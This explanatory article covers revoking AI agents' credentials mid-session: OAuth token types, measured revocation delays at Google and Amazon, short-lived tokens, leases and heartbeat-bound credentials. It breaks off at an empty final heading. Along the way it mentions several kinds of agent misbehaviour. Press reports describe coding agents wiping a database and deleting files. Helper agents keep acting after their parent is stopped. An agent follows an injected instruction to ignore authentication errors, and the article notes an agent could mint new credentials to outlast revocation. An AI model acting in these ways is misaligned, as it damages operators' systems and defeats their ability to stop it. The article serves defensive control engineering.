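# Continuous access evaluation and mid-session credential revocation for AI agents

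## What does it mean to withdraw an AI agent's permissions while it is running?

Mid-session revocation means withdrawing a program's authority to act on other systems while the program is still running and before that authority would have expired. It is part of a wider practice called continuous access evaluation, in which services keep checking throughout a session whether a user or program should still have access. Older systems checked only at sign-in. Identity engineers developed both ideas for people using phones and office software. The two matter more for AI agents, because an agent can spend money or change records for hours with nobody watching each step.

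An AI agent is an ordinary program built around a language model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft adopted by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards. It describes the usual loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model returns text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The program makes the call, which might query a database or charge a card, returns the result to the model, and repeats the process until a stopping condition is met. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

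The model only produces text. The program around it carries out the actions and normally has to present a credential with each call. Kasselman and colleagues want the model to have no access to those credentials, because a hostile instruction hidden in a document could trick it into disclosing them. Withdrawing an agent's permissions means changing what its credentials give access to, and how hard that is depends on the kind of credential and on who checks it.

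### Tokens and the parties that handle them

Most of these credentials follow OAuth 2.0, the internet standard set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012). Before OAuth, someone who wanted a printing service to fetch photos from an album site had to give the service their album password, which gave it full access to the account. The owner could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other service that used it. OAuth was designed partly to let owners cut off one service without affecting the others.

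OAuth defines four roles. The *resource owner*, often a person, can grant access. The *client* is the program that wants access, in this case the agent. The *authorization server* checks who the owner is, obtains the owner's approval and issues tokens. The *resource server* hosts the resource, such as photos, a database or a payment function, and accepts or rejects each request.

The client sends an *access token* with its requests. The token grants a set of permissions, called its *scope*, for a limited time. Scope is a list of short labels that the authorization server defines, such as `orders:write`. The client may also receive a *refresh token*, which lasts longer and is used only to get new access tokens. The client sends it to the authorization server, never to a resource server. Under Hardt's rules, a renewed access token can have the same scope as before or a narrower one, so each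 renewal is a chance to reduce the agent's permissions.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes the two main designs for access tokens, which affect how soon a revocation takes effect. A *self-contained token* includes its own terms, typically signed, so a resource server can check it without contacting another server. A *reference token* is an identifier that the resource server must look up with the authorization server, a query called *introspection*. The authorization server can therefore refuse a revoked reference token the next time a resource server queries it. A resource server has no reason to make that query for a self-contained token, so the token may keep working for a while after it is revoked.

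Proving identity and granting permission are separate, although one token often does both. In the common signed format, one field names the client and another names the person or system it acts for, which helps establish who is calling. The token's scope and the resource server's own policy determine what the caller may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. Revocation usually concerns permission, as when an operator knows which agent is calling but no longer wants it to spend money.

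### A decision made once, at login

For human users, services have mostly settled both matters at sign-in. Tulshibagwale (2019) called this "fire and forget" in *Re-thinking federated identity with the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol*, a proposal from Google. Under federated login, one identity provider vouches for a user to many separate applications, and the sessions can last hours or even days. Tulshibagwale gives the example of a worker who logs in to a customer database by phone in the United States and then flies to China. The database provider should notice and reconsider the worker's access, but had no easy way to do so. Companies once checked every access against a central server, but that design could not handle the traffic of cloud services spread over many networks, so the industry gave up the repeated checks.

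Granting access once at sign-in is tolerable for an office worker, who does a fairly predictable job at human speed and goes home, but it suits an agent much less well. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) emphasises that users give an agent a goal and the agent picks the concrete operations as information comes in. Permissions that made sense for the expected operations may be too broad, or wrong, for the ones the agent chooses. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) makes the same point about consent. OAuth records consent once, when the owner approves the grant, and the agent may still be relying on it hundreds of calls later for actions the owner never pictured. Surapani and colleagues conclude that systems should decide access at each tool call rather than rely on one broad credential from the start of the job.

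Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that companies have run long background jobs on delegated authority for years, and that existing tools such as refresh tokens still apply. That seems right about the mechanisms, but an agent, unlike a nightly batch job, can choose its next step, and this freedom can make an approval outdated in the middle of a run.

An agent can do damage faster than anyone can notice the problem and revoke its permissions. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that a Cursor coding agent had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged deletion by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both are press accounts, but the timescale is plausible for any program with permission to delete. When damage happens that fast, the outcome depends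 on the permissions the agent already had. Revocation helps with harm that builds up over minutes or hours.

### One purchase, step by step

A hypothetical purchasing agent shows how harm can build up while an agent keeps its permissions. A manager approves its access at 9 a.m. and goes into a meeting. The agent reads a supplier catalogue, writes to an order database six times a minute, and makes four $50 purchases a minute, for a total of $200. If it starts ordering the wrong parts and the manager notices after five minutes, it has already made 20 bad purchases worth $1,000 and 30 database writes that someone will have to correct. If nobody notices for an hour, it spends $12,000.

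Suppose the agent reaches the catalogue, the database and the payment function through three separate MCP servers. One purchase then goes like this:

1. The model returns a structured call: pay this supplier $50 for this order. The call contains no credential and has no effect by itself.
2. The host program reads the call. It can apply rules of its own at this point, such as a list of approved suppliers. It then attaches the access token for the payment tool and sends the request.
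3. The payment tool's server, which is the OAuth resource server here, checks the token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send a token with every HTTP request, and requires the server to confirm that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server in particular. An invalid or expired token earns an error with the code 401. A good token without the payment scope should earn a 403.
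4. The tool's server obtains a credential of its own for the payment service. It must not pass the agent's token along, since every extra holder of a token is another place to steal it from.
5. The payment service checks the tool server's credential, applies whatever limits it keeps on the account, and moves the money. The result travels back to the host program, which adds it to what the model reads next.

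If the access token is self-contained, the authorization server is not involved in these steps. It issued the token earlier and has no further contact with the agent until renewal, yet an operator would normally revoke access there. If the payment tool uses reference tokens, its server queries the authorization server during step 3, and the revocation can take effect at that point.

Each check also covers less than it appears to. A scope such as `payments:create` does not specify the supplier or the amount. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar case in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, and the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service can then correctly validate the credential and still deliver the message to the wrong recipient. In the purchasing example, a limit of $50 holds only if the host program, the tool's server or the payment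 service enforces it. None of the five steps checks whether the manager still wants the parts.

The example assumes remote tools. MCP makes authorization optional, and a local tool that communicates with the agent through standard input and output is supposed to take its credentials from its environment. Requests to such a tool may not include a token to revoke.

### Stopping, cancelling, revoking and downgrading

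An operator who wants a purchasing agent to stop buying the wrong parts can do four different things, all of which people loosely call "shutting it off."

| Act | What the operator does | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the process | Ends the host program | Its unexpired tokens, which still work for anything that holds a copy, including a restarted agent |
| Cancelling the task | Tells the agent to drop the current job | The running program and all its credentials, ready for the next job |
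| Revoking the credential | Has the authorization server invalidate a token or the whole grant | The running program, its plan and the data it has already collected |
| Downgrading the credential | Removes some rights, such as spending | Every other right, so the agent can go on making six database writes a minute |

Cancelling is the weakest of the four when something has gone wrong, because it works only if the program whose behaviour caused the alarm responds to the request. Stopping the process doesn't depend on the program's response, but many companies run software that automatically restarts a program when it stops. If the new copy loads the same saved tokens, the purchases resume.

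Revocation closes that gap if the operator revokes the right thing. The purchasing agent holds three access tokens, one for each server, and probably a refresh token or two. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, revoking a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if the authorization server supports revoking access tokens. A server that revokes an access token *may* also revoke the matching refresh token, but if it doesn't, the agent can fetch a replacement moments later. It is therefore safer to revoke the whole grant. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the revocation request for the client to send, for instance when a user logs out or uninstalls an app. An operator acting against a misbehaving agent would instead use the authorization server's own controls, which the standard allows. Authority that the agent has already handed to a helper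 program may need to be revoked separately.

None of the four acts cancels a purchase the agent has already submitted. Zhou and Zhang state that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has submitted, and that preventing the effect requires coordination with the service carrying it out. If the connection timed out just before the revocation, the operator may not know whether the $50 left the account.

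Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agent that loses its payment scope can quickly regain it. Its next purchase attempt returns a 403, and MCP rules advise a client acting for a user to respond by requesting a new token with the missing scope and all the scopes it had requested before. An agent that follows this advice will therefore ask for its spending rights back within about fifteen seconds of losing them. The downgrade holds only if the authorization server refuses the request or the manager doesn't approve it.

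## Why does a revoked credential keep working?

If the manager revokes the purchasing agent's whole grant and denies its request for a new one, the agent may still keep buying parts for seconds, minutes or even hours. Revocation changes a record at the authorization server, but the purchases go through a different machine, which may use an old copy of that record or never check it.

### Where the time goes

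The total exposure, from the agent's first bad purchase to its last, has four parts:

1. *Detection* runs from the first bad purchase until a person or a monitoring tool notices.
2. *Decision* runs from that moment until someone gives the order to revoke.
3. *Propagation* runs from the order until the news reaches the server that accepts or rejects the agent's requests.
4. *Enforcement* runs from the arrival of the news until that server rejects the requests.

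The revocation window covers only propagation and enforcement. Suppose an agent is spending $200 a minute and its manager notices after five minutes, when it has spent $1,000. Checking with the warehouse and finding the right control takes three more minutes, during which the agent spends another $600. The credential then keeps working for 16 minutes, the median that a security company measured for one kind of Google key, and the agent spends another $3,200. The window accounts for two thirds of the $4,800 total. With a four-second window, the total would be about $1,613.

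A shorter window helps much less when detection is slow. If nobody notices for an hour, the agent spends $15,800 with the 16-minute window and about $12,613 with the four-second one, roughly a fifth less.

Evidence from leaked credentials suggests that detecting the leak and deciding to revoke often take up nearly all of the time. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public code repositories. In July 2026 the company tested each credential it had found with the service that issued it, and 543,699 still worked. The median one had been public for 784 days. The count leaves out credentials that their owners had already revoked, so the median is not the typical time to revoke a leaked credential.

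GitGuardian, another company that searches for leaked secrets, avoids that bias by following one group of secrets over time. According to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), 64% of the valid secrets that GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. One reason for the delay, as the headline suggests, is that owners can't tell what else depends on the credential. If the purchasing agent shares a payment key with the accounts department's software, the manager has to consider whether revoking it would disrupt payroll. The manager can decide much faster if the agent has its own credentials.

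Charges can build up quickly before a revocation takes effect. A separate Truffle Security post (2026) about Google's Gemini models mentions a developer who incurred $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of the theft of a Gemini key. At that average rate of about $28 a minute, a 16-minute revocation window would have added roughly $450.

*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be revoked, or in the process of being revoked, within sixty seconds of its discovery. Those sixty seconds must also cover the decision to revoke. A person can hardly weigh the consequences in that time, so the target calls for software that revokes first and lets people review the case afterwards. For the purchasing agent, a sixty-second delay would cost $200.

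A delivery receipt is easy to mistake for proof that a revocation has been enforced. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), a paper on the gateways that sit between agents and their tools, divides the process into six steps: the issuer records the revocation, the issuer queues a message, the receiver acknowledges the message, the receiver stores it, the gateway begins to reject calls, and the unwanted effects stop. Any step can succeed while the next one fails. For example, a gateway might acknowledge the message but restart before storing it. The operator's dashboard would then show the message as delivered while the agent kept making purchases.

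According to the paper, a failed request also doesn't prove that the revocation worked, since a general outage would produce the same result. An operator who wants proof can send two harmless requests through the same gateway, one with the revoked credential and one with a valid credential. If both fail, the gateway may be down.

### What the OAuth revocation standard covers

OAuth's revocation standard from 2013, also known as RFC 7009, deals with the start of this path. Lodderstedt and colleagues add one web address to the authorization server, the revocation endpoint, and define an exchange between that server and the client:

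1. The client sends the token it wants to revoke, along with its own credentials and an optional hint about the type of token.
2. The authorization server checks the credentials and checks that it issued the token to this client. If either check fails, it refuses.
3. The server invalidates the token and, depending on its policy, related ones.
4. The server replies with the code 200. If it replies with 503 instead, the client must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

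The resource server has no part in this exchange, and the standard defines no message that would inform it.

Even after a token is revoked, the standard relies on the client to stop using it. After a 200 reply, the client must not try to use the token again. An honest app will comply, but a misbehaving agent may not.

A 200 reply to a revocation request doesn't mean that a working token was revoked. The server sends the same reply for a token that was already invalid, because the client couldn't do anything useful with an error. If an operator's script submitted a truncated copy of the token, it would probably get a 200 while the real token kept working.

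The standard requires every implementation to be able to revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends that it be able to revoke access tokens. Revoking the purchasing agent's refresh token therefore always stops further renewals, but if the server can't revoke access tokens, those it has already issued keep working until they expire. Lodderstedt and colleagues tell companies to allow for this in their risk analysis.

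Even when an authorization server cancels an access token, it changes only its own database. If the payment tool accepts self-contained tokens, its server checks the signature with a key it already holds, then reads the expiry time, intended recipient and scope from the token. The authorization server fixed all of these when it issued the token, so the revoked token still passes every check until it expires, and the purchase goes through. With Microsoft's default one-hour lifetime, a token could keep working for most of an hour after it is revoked.

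The standard names three ways to limit the delay before a revocation takes effect. The authorization server can issue short-lived tokens, which caps the delay at the token's remaining life, or it can issue reference tokens. The authorization server and resource server can also share revocations over a private channel, though no standard for this existed in 2013.

Lodderstedt and colleagues also note a delay unrelated to token design. Invalidation is supposed to take effect immediately, but in practice it may reach some servers before others.

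### Cached answers and copies that lag

Looking up a permission takes time. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a gateway that carries out an agent's cloud operations only if the agent presents a valid certificate. Checking the certificate locally took about a quarter of a millisecond, while querying the live state of the target system took 12 milliseconds on one platform and 85 on another. A service that handles many requests therefore has good reason to look up a permission once and reuse the answer for a while. Engineers call the stored answer a *cache* and the period for which it stays usable its *time to live*.

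A stored answer becomes outdated when the permission behind it changes. If the payment tool's server stores the answer "this agent may buy" for five minutes, it can keep approving purchases until that time is up, even after the revocation has reached the record it will check next. This enforcement delay adds to any propagation delay. If the record can lag by two minutes and the server keeps its answers for five, a revoked credential can keep working for up to seven minutes.

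The broker paper shows how directly such settings determine the delay. Its gateway polled a revocation service every five seconds and kept cached data for five seconds. The longest delay between a revocation and the rejection of all requests was 5.2 seconds, and the mean was 2.6. These figures are expected because a revocation comes at a random moment between two queries, so the wait averages half the interval, plus a little for the network. Polling every second would cut the mean to about 0.6 seconds and multiply the number of queries by five.

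Large services add a second source of delay. One central record can't serve them, so they keep copies on many servers in many places and update the copies at different times. *Eventual consistency* is the promise that all copies will eventually agree if changes stop, but it sets no deadline. Some servers will reject a deleted key almost immediately while others keep accepting it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses this design for IAM, the service that decides what each user and program may do. AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* distinguishes the control plane, where administrators create and delete permissions, from the data plane, which approves or rejects requests. A change appears in the control plane immediately but takes several seconds or longer to reach the data plane. An operator who deletes an agent's key will find it gone from the list of keys, but the data plane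 may still accept it.

AWS says it uses eventual consistency because of traffic. The permission check handled a couple of thousand requests a second in 2011 and over half a billion by 2023, and eventual consistency lets each region keep answering quickly. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* recommends keeping permission changes out of an application's critical paths, because a change may stay invisible until cached data times out. That advice is meant for developers who want their software to stay up, but it also matters for stopping an agent. An emergency stop that works by editing a permission is itself a critical path, and there is no guarantee of when it will take effect.

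*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares the problem with a long-standing one in chip design. Each processor core keeps its own copy of parts of the memory, and when one core changes a value, the other copies are briefly out of date. Permissions spread across many agents behave in much the same way. The paper simulated a banking system of ten agents in which a revocation took ten time steps to cross the network, and agents completed operations in the meantime. In another scenario, a single agent performs 100 operations per step and the network delay is five steps, so it could perform 500 operations before the revocation arrives unless some other limit stops it. The harm is the rate of action multiplied by the delay, and this also applies to the slower purchasing agent.

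### Measured delays at Google and Amazon

Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, a report by the security company Aikido, gives the most careful public measurement of a revocation window. It covers Google's standard API keys, which programs use to call services such as Maps and Gemini. An API key is a plain string with no terms written into it, so a server has to look it up, much as it would a reference token. Even with that lookup, a deleted key keeps working for a time.

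In each trial, Leon's team created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until no valid response had come back for several minutes. They ran ten trials over two days from a home internet connection on the US East Coast. The deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range of nearly 8 to nearly 23. The team ran a spot check a few weeks later to try to rule out a temporary network fault.

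The cutoff was uneven, with 79% of requests succeeding one minute after deletion in one trial and 5% in another. The team repeated the test with five more keys, sending requests at the same time from virtual machines in the United States, Europe and Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% from the American and European machines and 22% from the Asian one. This is consistent with each request landing on one of many servers, only some of which had an updated copy. Leon could only observe Google's system from outside and doesn't claim to know the cause.

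These figures could be too low. When only a small share of servers still accept a key, a tester who sends a few requests a second can miss them. Leon says the team kept the rate modest out of respect for Google's systems and can't tell whether more requests would have shown a longer window.

In 16 minutes, the purchasing agent would make 96 database writes and 64 purchases worth $3,200 if every request succeeded. If the payment function accepted only 49% of purchase requests and the agent never retried, about 31 purchases would go through, for about $1,570. But many programs retry failed calls, and each retry may reach a server that still accepts the key, so an agent that retries several times would get close to the full $3,200.

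Leon's team also tested two other kinds of Google credential. Deletion took effect in about a minute for one of the newer Gemini keys and in about five seconds for a service account key, which identifies a program rather than a person. Leon gives only rounded figures for these tests, so they are weaker evidence than the ten-trial result, but the gap is much too large to come from rounding.

For Amazon, Leon cites an earlier finding by Eduard Agavriloae that deleted AWS access keys kept working for about four seconds, which agrees with Amazon's own "several seconds or longer." At $200 a minute, the agent would spend about $13 on average in that time. Because it makes one $50 purchase every fifteen seconds, it would usually buy nothing more, but about one time in four it would make one more purchase.

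An operator can also cut an agent off by editing the policy that grants it a role or removing it from a group that has access, but these changes can take longer to take effect than deleting a key. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says a policy change typically takes two minutes, but can take seven or longer. A change of group membership typically takes several minutes and can take hours. Removing a member is generally slower than adding one, which is a problem in an emergency.

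Microsoft's documentation gives even longer delays, of up to a day, for changes to group membership and to its conditional access policies, which control who may sign in and under what conditions. Microsoft attributes this to replication between its identity service and services such as Exchange Online, and says it has cut the delay to two hours for some policy updates. It tells administrators to revoke the user's sessions directly if they can't wait. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation exists partly to shorten such delays.

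| What the operator changes | Delay | Basis | Writes in that time | Spending in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes an Amazon access key | About 4 seconds | Measured | 0 or 1 | About $13 |
| Deletes a Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Measured | 0 or 1 | About $17 |
| Deletes a newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | Measured | 6 | $200 |
| Edits a Google Cloud policy | Typically 2 minutes | Documented | 12 | $400 |
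| Deletes a standard Google API key | Median about 16 minutes | Measured | 96 | $3,200 |
| Deletes a standard Google API key | Longest about 23 minutes | Measured | 138 | $4,600 |
| Changes a Microsoft group or policy | Up to 1 day | Documented | 8,640 | $288,000 |

The last row is a worst case, not a forecast. The documented delay applies to Microsoft's own services, most companies would notice the losses long before they reached $288,000, and a payment account would normally have a limit. Even so, two operators who "cut off" the same agent can get results that differ by a factor of thousands, depending on which control they use.

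Operators also have trouble telling when a revoked credential has stopped working. Leon found that the Google console removes a deleted key from view and offers no way to confirm that it no longer works. The console's traffic chart does show requests by credential, so a valid request under the deleted key means the key still works. Rejected requests are less informative because the chart groups those from all deleted keys under one label, so they could come from the agent or from a forgotten service with an old key. Leon advises treating the deletion of a standard key as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's usage throughout.

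### How much of the delay is a choice

Google runs all three kinds of credential in Leon's test, but the median delay for standard keys was nearly 200 times that for service account keys. Distance and traffic can't explain all of that difference, because service account keys also work across Google's worldwide network, and a deletion reaches the servers that check them in seconds. At least part of the 16 minutes must come from the design of the system for standard keys, including how often its servers refresh their copies.

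This argument has limits. The three types may carry very different amounts of traffic, and an older system can be expensive to rebuild without disrupting the customers who depend on it. Faster updates also mean more messages between servers, and a server that requires fresh information needs a rule for when it can't get any. The broker paper's gateway *failed closed*, meaning it rejected every request once its cache had expired and it could not reach the revocation service. At a company the size of Amazon, failing closed could turn a network fault into an outage for many customers. A purchasing agent that sits idle for ten minutes does its owner very little harm, so an operator can reasonably demand fresher checks for an agent's payments than a cloud provider would apply to all its traffic.

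Google at first closed Leon's report as "won't fix," and TechNadu's *Google API Keys Remain Usable After Deletion for up to 23 Minutes* says the company described the propagation delay as intended. Google documents eventual consistency for access changes, but according to Leon, it doesn't document this behaviour for API keys specifically, and the deletion dialog told users that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Even if the delay was a reasonable engineering decision, the dialog misinformed people responding to an emergency. On May 22, 2026, Google reopened the report and began treating it as a P0 bug, which usually means the highest priority.

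Google has also been moving Gemini users off standard API keys, which are slow to stop working after deletion. Truffle Security reports that the Gemini API began rejecting standard keys without usage restrictions on June 19, 2026, and that Google planned to end Gemini support for all standard keys by September. The replacement keys are tied to service accounts. A reply in *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, a thread on Google's developer forum, confirms that Google's AI Studio now issues only the new type. The developer who started the thread couldn't get a new key to work with Google's own software library and wanted the old kind back. Leon found that standard keys for Maps and for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, are also slow to stop working after deletion, and the Gemini change doesn't replace those.

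## How much do short-lived tokens and leases help?

Servers keep accepting a deleted key until the deletion propagates to them. A self-contained token avoids this problem because it carries its own expiry time. The operator only has to make the authorization server stop issuing the agent new tokens. The agent's access then ends when its current token expires, so the delay depends mostly on the token lifetime set in advance.

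### The arithmetic of expiry

Suppose an access token lasts L minutes and the agent renews it exactly when it expires. The timing of the operator's order to revoke doesn't depend on the renewal schedule, so the order is equally likely to come at any point in the token's life. A token that is t minutes old has L − t minutes left, so the average time left when the order comes is L/2 minutes. The worst case is L minutes, when the order comes just after a renewal.

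The table below shows the results for the purchasing agent, which makes six database writes and spends $200 each minute. The last column assumes a company with 10,000 agents that hold one token each.

| Token lifetime | Average after the order | Worst case | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 180 writes, $6,000 | 360 writes, $12,000 | About 3 |
| 15 minutes | 45 writes, $1,500 | 90 writes, $3,000 | About 11 |
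| 5 minutes | 15 writes, $500 | 30 writes, $1,000 | About 33 |
| 1 minute | 3 writes, $100 | 6 writes, $200 | About 167 |

Cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes saves $5,500 per incident on average. Cutting it to one minute saves only another $400 and requires five times as many renewals. The agent spends $1,600 in the eight minutes before the manager gives the order, so with a lifetime of about five minutes or less, most of the loss occurs before the order.

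Real systems usually do somewhat worse than L/2. Many clients renew early to avoid holding an expired token. If an agent renews a one-hour token after 50 minutes, the token it holds has between 10 and 60 minutes left, and the average rises from 30 minutes to 35. Servers also tend to accept tokens for a short time after expiry, in case their clocks disagree with the issuer's. Two minutes of leeway hardly matters for a one-hour token, but it extends the worst case for a five-minute token to seven minutes.

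An operator who wants to shut everything down must also wait for the last token to expire. If the purchasing agent obtained its three tokens at unrelated times, the last one expires after 3L/4 on average, or 45 minutes with one-hour tokens. For n tokens the average is nL/(n + 1), so a company that cuts off a hundred agents at once will wait nearly the full hour before the last one stops.

### What short lifetimes cost

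At each renewal, the authorization server has to check the agent's credentials, look up its grant and sign a new token. Thirty-three renewals a second is a modest load, and even 100 a second, if each agent held three tokens, is manageable. Simultaneous renewals are a bigger problem. If a scheduler starts all 10,000 agents at 9 a.m., their five-minute tokens all expire at 9:05 and the server receives 10,000 requests almost at once. Engineers can avoid this by slightly randomizing each agent's renewal time.

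Short-lived tokens make authorization server outages more disruptive. An agent that can't reach the server stops when its token expires, so an outage longer than the token lifetime L stops every agent. Suppose the server is down for ten minutes and 10,000 agents have evenly spread renewal times. With five-minute tokens, all of them stop, for an average of seven and a half minutes each. With one-hour tokens, only about one in six stops, for an average of five minutes. When the server recovers, the agents with five-minute tokens also send it 10,000 renewal requests at once.

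An agent that renews its five-minute token after four minutes can keep working through any authorization server outage shorter than a minute. But early renewal also lengthens the average revocation window from two and a half minutes to three, because any time an agent can work without the authorization server is also time it can keep working after a revocation.

Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes for its own services. According to its documentation, this "blunt object" approach made the services less pleasant to use and less reliable without eliminating the risk. Microsoft now notifies services of important changes instead, and it issues tokens lasting up to 28 hours for services that support these notifications.

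Only part of that experience carries over to agents. An agent can renew its token in the background without interrupting a user with sign-in prompts. The reliability problem remains and can be worse for an agent halfway through a job. If the purchasing agent records an order in the database and then can't get a token to pay for it, someone has to sort out the mismatch. But if the work isn't urgent, the agent's owner may accept some idle time in return for a limit on losses.

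### What the US government recommends

On September 15, 2026, NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, announced the final version of Interagency Report 8587, its guidance on protecting tokens, written with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, the report recommends that access tokens be valid for no more than an hour and requires servers to reject expired ones. Following the guidance is voluntary.

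The NIST and CISA report covers the signed tokens that AI agents use, but leaves the wider risks of agent access to separate guidelines that the two agencies are still developing. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the report also covers revocation and session management, and that it focuses mainly on signed tokens rather than tokens a server has to look up.

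A one-hour maximum token lifetime is long for an agent that spends money. The purchasing agent could stay within that limit and still spend $12,000 after its manager tried to stop it. The December 2025 draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, by Galluzzo and Regenscheid, called for shorter lifetimes where the protected resource carries more risk, and for cloud providers to let their customers set the length.

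In the draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid wrote that cutting off every access token for a given user is extremely complicated, and may be impossible, when many servers check signed tokens independently. They recommended pairing short-lived access tokens with refresh tokens, so that a provider can interrupt an agent's access at the next renewal without making every access token revocable. The draft would also require identity services to be able to end a session on suspicion of compromise. It called for additional controls on refresh tokens that programs use, such as software that looks for signs of theft. Nearly 250 public comments then shaped the final text.

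For high-risk uses, the draft suggested considering tokens that work only once. The purchasing agent would need a new token for each payment, so if the authorization server refused to issue the next one, the agent could make at most one more $50 purchase. With 10,000 such agents, the authorization server would have to issue about 667 payment tokens a second, and each payment server would need to keep a record of the tokens it had already accepted.

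The limit of L holds only if renewal is the agent's sole way to get a new credential. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026), a security blog post, describes a CISA exercise in which testers acting as attackers used a stolen refresh token to create a new application credential, which kept working after the defenders had dealt with the original user account. The post is secondhand and gives few details, but an agent could plausibly do the same. An operator who relies on expiry should give the agent no permission to create keys, accounts or other credentials.

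Short lifetimes also do little against someone who can forge tokens. Mascellino reports that in one of the two incidents behind the guidance, foreign attackers used an exposed signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Such an attacker can sign a new token whenever the old one expires, without contacting the authorization server.

### Leases

A token that an agent must keep renewing is a kind of *lease*, a right that expires unless someone renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease guarantees that, for a set time, nobody will change a file without the approval of the computer holding the lease. If that computer crashes, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change, so one broken machine can't block changes forever. Google's Chubby and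 the open-source ZooKeeper, which help groups of servers coordinate, later used the same idea, with clients sending regular messages to renew their rights.

The main advantage of a lease for an agent is that access expires if nobody acts, whereas a permanent key works until someone revokes it. But OAuth renewal is usually automatic. The authorization server keeps granting new tokens until an operator intervenes, so an unattended agent can keep renewing all day.

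A company could instead require a person to approve each renewal. If the manager had to confirm the purchasing agent's spending every 30 minutes, an unwatched agent could spend at most $6,000 before it stopped. This limits both the time before anyone notices a problem and the revocation window, whereas shortening an automatically renewed token reduces only the window. But the manager would get 16 requests in an eight-hour day and might soon approve them without looking.

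### Heartbeat-bound credentials

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) adapts the lease to agents that start other agents. In the paper's example, a coding assistant launches 50 helpers with one-hour tokens and then starts producing insecure code. The operator shuts the assistant down, but the helpers, which Deochake calls zombie agents, keep changing and deploying code until their tokens expire. The scheme deals with the time limit, which is one part of the larger problem of how an operator can reclaim authority that an agent has passed on.

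Each parent agent has a pair of keys for this purpose. It signs messages with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. When the parent starts a child, it derives a separate signing key for the child and issues it a credential. The credential contains a fingerprint, computed from the parent's public key and the child's name, that ties the child to this parent. The servers that the child will use store the parent's public key in advance. The scheme then works as follows:

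1. The parent signs a short message at regular intervals, typically every ten seconds. This is the *heartbeat*. It contains the number of the current interval, takes up about 168 bytes, and goes to every child.
2. When the child calls a tool, the tool's server sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with the latest heartbeat and returns the result with its credential. Because the random number changes each time, a copy of an old reply is useless.
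3. The server checks the age of the heartbeat against its own clock. It also checks the parent's signature, the fingerprint in the credential, and the child's signature. It needs no other server for any of this.
4. If the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too. The server rejects the child once the last heartbeat is too old, even though nobody has sent the server a revocation message.

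Deochake proves that a child can keep working for at most Wmax + Δh + ε after its parent stops. Wmax is the maximum age at which a server accepts a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the server's. In the main configuration, Wmax is 30 seconds and Δh is 10 seconds.

The extra Δh comes from the server counting age in whole intervals. It accepts a heartbeat from the current interval or any of the three before it, so one signed at noon works until 12:00:40. The child has 40 seconds left if the operator stops the parent immediately after that signature, and 30 seconds if the operator stops it just before the next one, at 12:00:10. The average is 35 seconds when the clocks agree, and a server clock that runs one second slow adds a second. A purchasing agent under this scheme could make at most four more writes and three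 more purchases.

### What the tests found

Deochake first measured the basic delay, which was at most 39.2 seconds with heartbeats every ten seconds and 7.8 seconds with heartbeats every two. The predicted maximums were 40 and eight seconds.

In other tests, agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reviewed code and ran database queries and shell commands in an isolated environment. Across five tasks, the checks raised total running time by 0.71%, from 19,561 to 19,700 milliseconds. That is plausible, since each check took about 6.5 milliseconds and each model call took more than a second.

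In one trial, the operator killed the parent of five working agents. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds before the trial ended, and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The agents made about four calls a second in both cases, so the difference came from the shorter window.

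A larger trial had 49 agents on four levels: one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 helpers below them. When the operator killed the top agent, all 48 others lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit for the settings used.

Deochake also gave an agent a hostile instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. An agent restrained only by filters on its inputs and outputs made 20 more successful calls after revocation. With heartbeats, the agent still tried to continue, but the server rejected all ten attempts. The result shows the value of putting the check outside the agent. A server that rejects expired tokens would provide the same protection, but not until the token expires.

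### The claimed 90-fold gain

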